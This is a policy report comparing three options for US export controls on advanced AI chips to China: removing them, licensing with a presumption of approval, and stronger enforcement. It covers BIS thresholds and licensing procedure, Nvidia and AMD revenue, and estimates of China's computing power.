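# Policy options for US advanced chip exports: removing controls, licensing with a presumption of approval, and stronger enforcement

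## How the United States controls exports of advanced chips

The United States requires a license to export its most capable artificial intelligence chips to China and many other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues the licenses and investigates violations. Three competing proposals would change this policy. The first would remove the controls and let US companies sell freely to China. The second would keep the license requirement but grant licenses by default. The third would keep the current restrictions and put more effort into enforcing them.

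The policy matters because the supply of these chips is concentrated in a few countries. US companies design the best ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and US, Japanese and Dutch firms build the machines that TSMC and its rivals use. According to Khawam (2026) in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, China's own designs lag and its factories cannot make as many advanced chips as its AI companies want.

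### What the chips do

Advanced AI chips perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. They are used for training, in which a developer builds a model by running vast amounts of data through it, and for inference, in which the finished model responds to users.

Training AI models and running them, which is called inference, both require many chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced, would have controlled exports of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one H100 running nonstop at top speed would need roughly 3,200 years to do that much training. Twenty thousand H100s, each averaging 40 percent of top speed, would finish in a little under five months. Generating a single answer takes far less computation,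 but a popular service handles requests around the clock, and the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory as it generates text. Fast memory can therefore matter more than fast arithmetic for inference.

The debate often refers to a few Nvidia and AMD chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, released the H100 in 2022. The H20 is a scaled-down variant of the H100 that Nvidia announced for China in November 2023, after BIS had blocked its earlier China models. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has more and faster memory. Blackwell is the next generation, followed by Vera Rubin, which pairs a Rubin GPU with a Vera central processor. AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, makes the MI308 for the Chinese market and the more powerful MI325X, which competes with the H200.

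### Total processing performance and the thresholds

BIS sorts chips by their specifications. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rulebook, contain a list of controlled items, and advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of that list. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

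The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. For an H100 working at 16 bits, the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a designer cannot lower the score by quoting a different precision.

The official definition uses "MacTOPS", trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and doubles them because each step contains two operations. The technical note reproduced by Gomsa (2026), a trade-services firm, adds two instructions. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The calculation must also use the chip's speed for dense matrices, which excludes a shortcut that skips zeros. Nvidia's advertised speeds often include that shortcut, and using those speeds in the formula gives twice the correct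 TPP.

Since November 2023, the main category, 3A090.a, has covered every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 has more than three times that. The category also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each fall below the TPP threshold, and the buyer could wire them together. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Below a TPP of 4,800, both categories apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers.

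These numbers replaced an earlier test that Nvidia had found easy to satisfy. The first controls, in October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but otherwise kept most of their power. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS then replaced the link-speed test with TPP and density, and Nvidia designed the H20 around those measures. With a TPP of just under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9, the H20 narrowly misses both tests for the lower category, but its memory is fast enough to make it a good inference chip.

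BIS can also require a license for a particular chip below the thresholds by writing to the company, as it did for the H20 in April 2025. A chip's score is therefore a strong indication of whether the seller needs a license, but not a guarantee.

Two other rules use TPP, but neither changes which chips count as advanced. Since January 2026, applications to export a chip to China have qualified for more lenient review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, and so does the MI325X, though its TPP of about 20,900 is only just low enough. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, does not qualify. A November 2026 rule on rented computing power sets a threshold of 12 million for the total TPP that a data center supplies to Chinese and certain other customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US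 AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which agrees with the calculation above.

### Where BIS gets its powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has delegated much of that power to the executive branch, mainly through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) in the case of chips. The act authorizes BIS to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and prohibit unlicensed exports. It covers shipments from US soil, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

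ECRA also lets BIS issue rules quickly. Most federal agencies must publish a draft regulation and take comments before issuing a binding rule. BIS does not have to, and its January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published. Administrations can use this freedom to loosen controls or to tighten them, which partly explains why the policy has changed direction so often.

The act's authority over remote access to chips is less settled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing power over a network was a service outside the EAR, and that it had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access. The bill did not pass, but BIS issued its rule anyway. Nobody seriously doubts its authority over sales of physical chips, which are the subject of most of the debate.

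### One application, from exporter to decision

A US company that wanted to sell several thousand Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud provider in Shanghai would first classify the product. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so it falls under export control classification 3A090.a, or 4A090 if it ships inside a server.

Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination and buyer. Under the October 2023 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), advanced chips need a license when sent to countries in three EAR groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The rule exempts close US partners in these groups. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered recipients. Holland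 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a further addition, with an exception for preapproved entities.

Changing the delivery address would not help the Shanghai buyer, because a separate provision requires a license anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies doubted that this provision still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that it does, including to subsidiaries abroad. The exporter must also check the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license of their own and usually do not get one.

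Some sales do not need an individual license because they qualify for a license exception, a standing permission with conditions. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers less capable data-center chips and powerful chips that their makers do not intend for data centers, such as those in gaming cards. The H200 fits neither category, so the company applies for a license through BIS's online system.

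BIS then applies its default review policy for applications of that kind. Until January 2026, the default for China was a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review for chips under the 21,000 and 6,500 limits, provided the seller exports them from the United States to a user in China or Macau and supplies a long certification. The presumption of denial still applies to everything else bound for D:5 countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies' operations elsewhere. H200s are therefore now more likely to be licensed for a Chinese firm's data center in Shanghai than for the same firm's data center in Kuala Lumpur.

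Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, gives the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review license applications submitted to BIS. BIS has nine days to pass an application on, and the departments have thirty days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee of officials from Commerce and the three reviewing departments, whose chair, a Commerce appointee, makes the decision. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote. It can then appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. The whole process should take no more than ninety days, not counting time spent on, for example, requests for more information or checks on the buyer.

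At every stage of this process, the default determines who has to make the argument. The burden is on officials who want to approve a sale under a presumption of denial, and on those who want to stop it under a presumption of approval. In the second case, a skeptical department must be willing to appeal within days and use political capital on one shipment among many.

Approval to sell the H200 comes with conditions. The exporter must show that US customers will face no delays and that its shipments to China and Macau will total no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers, measured by total processing performance. It must also rule out military users, describe the buyer's security and customer screening, and list any customers in China and seven other named places who will use the chips over a network. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm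 what kind of chip is leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies largely on information the exporter gathers from its customer to track what happens to the chips afterwards.

Other parts of the government can also take over writing the rules. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release for the November rule, describes the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, neither of which votes on ordinary license applications. WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign of disagreement inside the government about whether to issue the rule.

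### How US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and many could ship to customers in Asia without entering the United States. BIS controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC's plants rely on US machines and its customers rely on US design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. An H200 that would need a license to ship from California to Shanghai also needs one to ship there from Taiwan.

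BIS expanded this reach in stages. In 2020 it extended the rule to stop foreign factories from using US tools to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. In October 2022 it wrote a version for advanced computing chips, and a year later it applied that version to more destinations. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method further into chipmaking equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule then made the chip version apply worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it scrapped most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

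Jurisdiction over a chip manufacturer does little to control exports if the manufacturer does not know whom it is making chips for. The customer who sends a design to a manufacturer such as TSMC may be acting for somebody else. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei used other design firms to have TSMC produce its Ascend AI chips. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip manufacturers and for the companies that package and test chips. Under the rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-center chips unless the designer has approved or authorized status, or the manufacturer can show otherwise by one of a few set routes. The November 2026 rule narrowed those routes. Holland & Knight observes that it also excludes designers from some friendly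 countries, notably Israel, from authorized status, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Permission, default and policing

Much of the debate over chip exports mixes up three questions: whether a seller needs a license, whether it should expect to get one, and whether anyone checks that buyers and sellers follow the rules. Each policy option mainly addresses one of these questions.

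Removing the controls would end the license requirement. Sellers would no longer submit applications, so there would be no presumption of approval or denial and no application records in which the government could look up buyers. Some restrictions, including the Entity List and the bans on sales for military use, would remain unless the government also repealed them, but sellers would have to apply them using their own knowledge of the customer. The government could also remove only some of the controls. For example, raising the 4,800 threshold would free some chips from the license requirement and leave the rest subject to it.

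Under a presumption of approval, exporters would still need a license, but BIS would normally grant it. BIS adopted this default in October 2023 for destinations outside Macau and the D:5 countries, except where the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in one of them. The proposal would extend it to China. The default also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. Counting refusals would therefore understate how many exports a presumption of denial prevents.

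Enforcement targets smugglers, who do not apply for licenses, and people who divert chips after a lawful sale. Changing the default answer to license applications does not stop either group. Enforcement depends on inspectors, investigations, and what the law expects a seller to know about its customer. The Congressional Research Service identifies weaknesses in enforcement: BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China, and an exporter's liability for the final use of its goods depends on what it knew.

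Some of the proposals can be combined. A government could approve most chip sales to China and spend heavily on checking where the chips end up, or it could refuse most sales and check very little. Removing controls is much harder to combine with stronger enforcement, because without a license requirement there is far less to enforce.

This report compares the options on commercial benefit, protection and oversight. Commercial benefit means the revenue and market position that US companies gain, less what compliance and delay cost them. Protection means how far a policy keeps US computing power from adding to the capabilities of China's military and AI developers, taking into account what those buyers could get anyway from Chinese manufacturers, smugglers or rented data centers. Oversight means what the executive branch and Congress can learn about the trade, and whether they can halt a sale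 they object to. Requiring a license helps oversight even when BIS grants it, because the application identifies the buyer, the quantity and the declared use. The law generally requires BIS to keep license details confidential from the public, but makes an exception for requests from the responsible congressional committees.

### Chronology

BIS announced the first controls on advanced computing chips on October 7, 2022, and extended them to Macau in January 2023. It published the TPP thresholds on October 25, 2023, and they took effect on November 17. On December 5, 2024, BIS published further foreign direct product rules. It published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, and the due diligence rule for chip manufacturers the next day. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20. On May 13 it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in August it approved sales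 of the H20 and MI308 to China. In December 2025 the administration said it would allow sales of the H200. Case-by-case review began on January 15, 2026, and on January 21 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over such sales. BIS issued its guidance on overseas subsidiaries on May 31, 2026. The rule on rented computing power took effect on November 19, 2026, and in early December Congress was moving to put chip limits into the annual defense bill.

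## What sales to China are worth to US companies

The commercial case for selling chips to China is that the revenue pays for research that keeps US companies ahead of their rivals. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case and adds that a company with a larger market can spread the cost of a new design over more chips. The strength of the argument depends on the amounts of money involved, which have changed a great deal since 2022.

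### Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from China

Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2022, its last full fiscal year before the controls, put revenue from China at $7.1 billion, or 26 percent of the total. All the Nvidia figures for China here include Hong Kong.

According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia changed its method in 2025 and now assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, so later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. For the year to January 2025, the old method gave $17.1 billion for China and the new one gives $25.0 billion. The table below uses the new method throughout. Its annual figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) and its quarterly figures from the company's filing for the quarter to April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

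| Period | Controls on sales to China | China revenue | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | October 2022 rules, tightened in late 2023 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | Tightened rules, H20 still allowed | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | H20 needs a license from April | $9.7 billion | $44.1 billion | 22% |
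| Year to January 2026 | H20 needs a license for most of the year | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | A few H200 licenses, no H200 sales yet | $4.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 6% |

The 2023 tightening of export controls did not hold Nvidia's China revenue down for long. Nvidia warned that sales to the restricted destinations would fall significantly in the next quarter, but expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the decline (Fortune, 2023). It did, and China revenue also doubled over the following fiscal year, when the H20 was on sale.

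The April 2025 license requirement for the H20 did far more damage. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, because it had H20s in stock and had committed to buy more, and few other customers wanted a chip designed for China (Nvidia, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, 2026). The government licensed some H20 sales in August, but these brought in only about $60 million. By comparison, in the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia sold China $4.6 billion of data-center chips from Hopper, the generation that includes the H20 and H200.

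Much of Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies comes from products other than the advanced chips under export controls. In the quarter to April 2026, it shipped no Hopper data-center products to China but had $4.6 billion in revenue from customers headquartered there. Nvidia does not break down that figure, but it also sells gaming cards, workstation chips and networking equipment. Total China revenue therefore overstates the sales at stake in the chip controls, though it can also leave some out. When a Taiwanese manufacturer buys Nvidia chips, builds servers and sells them to a Chinese company, Nvidia records the revenue under Taiwan.

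Licensed sales picked up later in 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts sales of licensed Hopper products to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, about 2 percent of revenue. Nvidia has not said how much of this came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's total revenue grew by $19.6 billion from the previous quarter, eight times the value of the licensed sales. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without giving a reason. In its November results, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, with none from data-center computing chips in China.

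AMD is smaller but relied on China about as heavily. In its annual reports, it listed China revenue of $5.2 billion in 2022, or 22 percent of its total, and $6.2 billion in 2024, or 24 percent. Those figures include PC and server processors, which AMD could mostly keep selling. When the government required a license for the MI308 in April 2025, AMD took a charge of about $800 million and estimated it would lose $1.5 billion in sales that year. It sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, just under 4 percent of its revenue that quarter.

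These figures cover sales under the controls, and what the companies could sell without them is much harder to estimate. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at $50 billion for that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's actual China revenue for roughly the same period was $19.7 billion, so on Huang's estimate the controls cost it about $30 billion, equal to 14 percent of its revenue. Huang was lobbying for looser controls at the time, and his estimate doesn't account for limits imposed by the Chinese government, which has since kept most licensed H200s out of the country. A fair range for the sales lost in 2025 is from nearly nothing to $30 billion, depending largely on what the Chinese government would have allowed.

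### From revenue to research

Nvidia's research and development spending rose from about $13 billion in the year to January 2025 to about $18.5 billion in the year to January 2026, while its China revenue fell by a fifth. As a share of total revenue, research spending fell from 9.9 percent to 8.6 percent. If Nvidia put 8.6 percent of every extra dollar into research, Huang's missing $30 billion would fund about $2.6 billion of it a year, and the $2.4 billion of licensed sales would fund about $200 million.

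Even these sums are probably too high, because Nvidia is not short of money for research. In the quarter to October 2026, its operating expenses, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion. It made an operating profit of $77.5 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. A company in this position seems unlikely to drop a promising chip design for lack of sales in China. The argument is stronger for a company with thin profits, or as a claim about incentives, because a company that expects a larger market has more reason to invest, however much cash it has.

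*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares research spending at the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor stocks. Schumacher used the companies' earnings calls to determine which ones the controls had affected. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies spent 68 percent more on research than in the two years before, while the others spent 27 percent more. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, both groups had raised their spending by about 30 percent.

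This result counts against the prediction that lost Chinese sales would reduce research budgets, but it does not mean that controls encourage research. Schumacher points out that the 2022 rules covered the chips and tools that AI data centers need, so the companies they hit also gained the most from the AI boom. Without the controls, those companies might have spent even more on research.

The last step, from research to a lasting US lead, has the least evidence. Schumacher found that patent filings rose 21 percent among companies affected by the Huawei restrictions and 12 percent among other companies, but could not yet count patents for the 2022 controls. A lead also depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers advance. Supporters of sales argue that US sales slow them by taking away customers, which is a separate argument from the one about research budgets.

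### Two studies of the wider industry

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates what the whole US chip industry could lose from export controls. It puts US chip companies' 2024 sales to China at $77 billion and considers losses of 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of those sales. To estimate the resulting cut in research spending, it multiplies the lost sales by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue that the US industry spends on research. Losing all sales to China would cut research spending by about $14 billion a year, from $56 billion, and the industry would support over 80,000 fewer jobs. In the 10 percent case, in which the United States blocks sales only to listed Chinese companies, the industry would lose about $8 billion in sales and $1 billion in research spending.

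The multiplication is correct, but the results depend almost entirely on the assumptions. The $77 billion covers every kind of chip, including $20 billion of memory and $10 billion of analog chips, most of which the AI chip rules do not cover. ITIF chose the percentages as scenarios rather than estimating them from an actual rule. It also assumed that US companies could not sell the chips to anyone else, and that foreign companies could make the sales instead because the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule. The United States does use that rule for advanced AI chips.

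ITIF calculates that Chinese companies would pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales, and that most of the rest would go to South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms. It divided the sales according to each country's existing share of the world market, which does not account for Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers. Still, $9 billion would raise Chinese chip companies' 2024 revenue by about a third.

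Forecasts of this kind also differ. CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* cites an older Boston Consulting Group estimate that a complete ban would cost US chip companies 37 percent of their revenue. ITIF's figure for the same ban works out to 24 percent.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured how US suppliers' share prices changed when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or two similar lists. It identified the suppliers from a commercial database and compared the share prices of 156 of them around each listing with the prices that general market movements would predict. The shares fell 2.5 percent more than predicted, or $857 million for the average supplier, for a total loss in market value of about $130 billion.

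Revenue at affected suppliers fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent relative to similar companies that also exported to China but had no customers listed by BIS. Capital investment did not fall significantly. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably for fear that those customers would resell to listed ones. Three years later, the suppliers had still not found replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

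This is much better evidence than ITIF's, and it shows that controls can hurt the companies that have to obey them. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, because the study covers bans on particular customers across many industries and its company accounts end in 2022, the year the chip controls began. The $130 billion is a one-time fall in share values, which includes investors' fears about future restrictions, not an annual loss of sales. The main analysis of company accounts also includes only cases in which a customer's first listing produced the supplier's worst share-price reaction. That restriction removed 17 of the 156 and tilts the sample toward companies that suffered, though the reported results without it are similar but noisier. Capital investment here means buildings and equipment, so the study does not settle what happens to research.

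The typical supplier in the study lost a customer and could not find another. Nvidia has customers waiting.

### When chips are scarce

According to the displacement argument, if a company can sell every chip it can get made, each chip it sells to China is one that another customer doesn't get. The company then gains only whatever extra the Chinese buyer pays, and the loss falls on the customer who goes without.

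Suppose a designer charges $30,000 for a chip and can get 100,000 of them made this quarter. Buyers in the United States and other unrestricted countries want 120,000, and a Chinese company orders another 20,000. The designer will sell out and earn $3 billion whether or not it accepts the Chinese order. Accepting it would leave 20,000 fewer chips for the other buyers, and the designer would gain only if the Chinese company paid a higher price. A 10 percent premium on those 20,000 chips would bring in an extra $60 million.

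Now suppose the designer can get 150,000 chips made. It sells 120,000 to the first group and still has enough for the Chinese order, which adds $600 million in revenue without delaying any other customer's order. At a gross margin of 75 percent, about what Nvidia earns, $450 million of that is gross profit. A ban on sales to China would cost this designer $450 million in gross profit when supply is ample, but only the $60 million premium when supply is scarce.

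Different chip models can compete for the same inputs, such as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes of it and the newer Blackwell Ultra carries 288, so two H200s use about as much as one Blackwell Ultra. If the supply of this memory limits production, an order for H200s can delay Blackwell production even when factories have plenty of capacity for both.

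Nvidia's own statements suggest that its chips are scarce. The company reported in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that cloud providers had sold out and that customers were fully using their installed chips. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), it forecast growth of about 70 percent for the next fiscal year and called the outlook "supply-constrained". Its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026), shows that its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion that quarter, mainly for memory and manufacturing. They had reached $390 billion by October, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes most of the latest increase to multiyear memory deals.

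Nvidia said in September 2025 that selling the H20 had not reduced its supply of other chips, and that it never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world. This may well be true of the H20. Nvidia had already built those chips and could hardly sell them elsewhere, so selling them to China did not displace other production. Shortages also ease over time, because a company that expects Chinese orders can reserve more memory and factory capacity in advance.

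But the denial seems to conflict with what Nvidia told investors a year later. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power could take $44 billion to $62 billion off Nvidia's data-center revenue in the next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the company would lose no revenue because of its backlog of demand, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). In July, Nvidia had said that the proposal could have a "material impact" on its business, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If other buyers will take every chip that the rule keeps from Chinese users, then selling those chips to Chinese users would have left fewer for other buyers. It is hard to see how Nvidia's Chinese sales could displace nobody at a time when the controls cost it little.

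### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to keep chip exports from displacing sales to US buyers. The bill would have required companies applying to export advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo to certify that they had first offered the chips to US buyers and had no backlog of US orders. This requirement would have had little effect on exporters when chips were plentiful, but it would have effectively banned the exports during a shortage.

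The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text that December. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, according to Bloomberg reporter Eastland, and Huang called it "detrimental" to the United States. The January 2026 licensing rule kept part of the idea in its no-delay condition, but it relies on exporters to vouch that their sales won't delay US orders and gives US buyers no right to claim the chips.

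The bill came up again in December 2026, when Huang told a Senate hearing that the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill that would do that. Huang said he did not know the bill's details. Banks has since moved on to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, regardless of US demand.

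ITIF suggests a simpler way to put US buyers first, which is to make chipmakers wait a fixed six or twelve months after a chip's release before taking Chinese orders. Companies could plan around a date and would no longer need to design special chips for China. But a fixed wait would delay sales unnecessarily if supply were ample, and it would end too soon if a shortage lasted for years, as the present one may.

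### The cost of licenses and of changing rules

Exporters spend time and money on a license even when BIS grants it. H200s bound for China also face a 25 percent tariff because the required testing takes place in the United States. Nvidia received its first H200 license in February 2026 but had earned nothing from the program by late April. The Chip Security Act, now in the defense bill, would add the cost of tracking chips after sale. Obeying US law can also create legal risk in China, where Fortune reported in 2025 that officials were asking whether compliance with the controls amounted to discrimination against Chinese customers.

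Unpredictable rules probably cost companies more than paperwork does. Nvidia's manufacturing lead times have sometimes exceeded twelve months, and it commits to buying parts well before it has a customer for the finished chip. Within a single production cycle in 2025, the government stopped H20 sales in April, reversed itself in July, and began issuing licenses in August after Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. The $4.5 billion charge was partly due to the strictness of the rule, but Nvidia would have had far fewer unsold chips if it had known about the rule a year earlier.

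Buyers in other countries have to plan around the same rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for exports to all but 18 close allies. The government abandoned it, then introduced new requirements for several Southeast Asian countries in November 2026. A company planning a data center in Malaysia can't be sure it will be able to buy the next generation of chips. ITIF warns that mandatory location tracking would also put off friendly governments, because they fear the United States could one day use it against them.

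ITIF offers no sales figures to support this, and Nvidia's accounts do not provide them because they record revenue by where the direct customer is headquartered. For now, buyers who distrust the United States have few good alternatives, because Chinese companies cannot make enough advanced chips even for their own market, but that could change within the life of a data center. Crosignani and colleagues found that when BIS listed a Chinese company, its existing suppliers outside the United States earned more, and those in US-allied countries gained the most. They give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which kept selling to China for years after the United States had restricted its own companies. ASML still expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Eastland. For AI chips, the foreign direct product rule blocks most such sales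 as long as foreign factories depend on US tools, but customers who worry about US rules have a reason to pay for factories that do not depend on them.

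## What US chips would add to China's computing power

Whether the revenue from China is worth having depends on what the chips would do for Chinese AI developers and on what the controls are for. Supporters of the controls want to preserve American developers' large lead in total computing power, keep the most advanced chip technology out of China, and deny the chips to China's military and intelligence services. They often treat these three aims as one. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis describes US policy since 2022 as an effort to keep "as large of a lead as possible", which best fits the first aim.

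A policy can achieve one of these aims and miss another. Banning Blackwell chips keeps Nvidia's newer design out of China, but a Chinese company that can buy enough H200s can still build a very powerful data center. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors tight controls, estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, the top Blackwell chip, if developers use 8-bit numbers. Renting B300s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer keeps the hardware out of China but adds as much to Chinese computing power as selling them would. Screening out military buyers doesn't protect the overall US lead if commercial buyers can order millions of chips. A cap on total sales does protect the lead, but a military laboratory might need only a few thousand of the chips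 the cap allows.

The buyer of an H200 gets its computing power without learning how to make one, and China's main difficulty is manufacturing. The rules treat finished chips and their components somewhat inconsistently. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by former National Security Council official McGuire, notes that the H200 contains a type of high-bandwidth memory that sellers may not ship to China on its own.

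### China's computing power by source

Analysts usually measure a country's computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One H100 equivalent corresponds to a TPP of about 15,800. The measure ignores memory, so it understates how useful some chips are. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, though it may be better for inference.

The most complete count of China's computing power is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies had obtained or could use remotely, mostly through the end of 2025.

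| Source | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Zakaria took the figures for Chinese-made chips and lawful imports from company reports and published sales estimates. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and the H20 for nearly half of the lawful imports. For diverted and rented chips, Zakaria set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, sampled from those ranges many thousands of times by computer, and used the median result. These estimates are very sensitive to new information. After news broke of an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro, Zakaria's median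 for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low end equals the sum of the separate estimates' low ends, and likewise for the high end, but it is unlikely that every estimate is that far off in the same direction.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, gives a higher estimate of diverted chips. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses court cases and reporting on China's gray market to reach a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both estimates build on the Center for a New American Security's figure of about 140,000 chips for 2024. The two differ mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Using Epoch AI's median would raise China's total to about 3 million.

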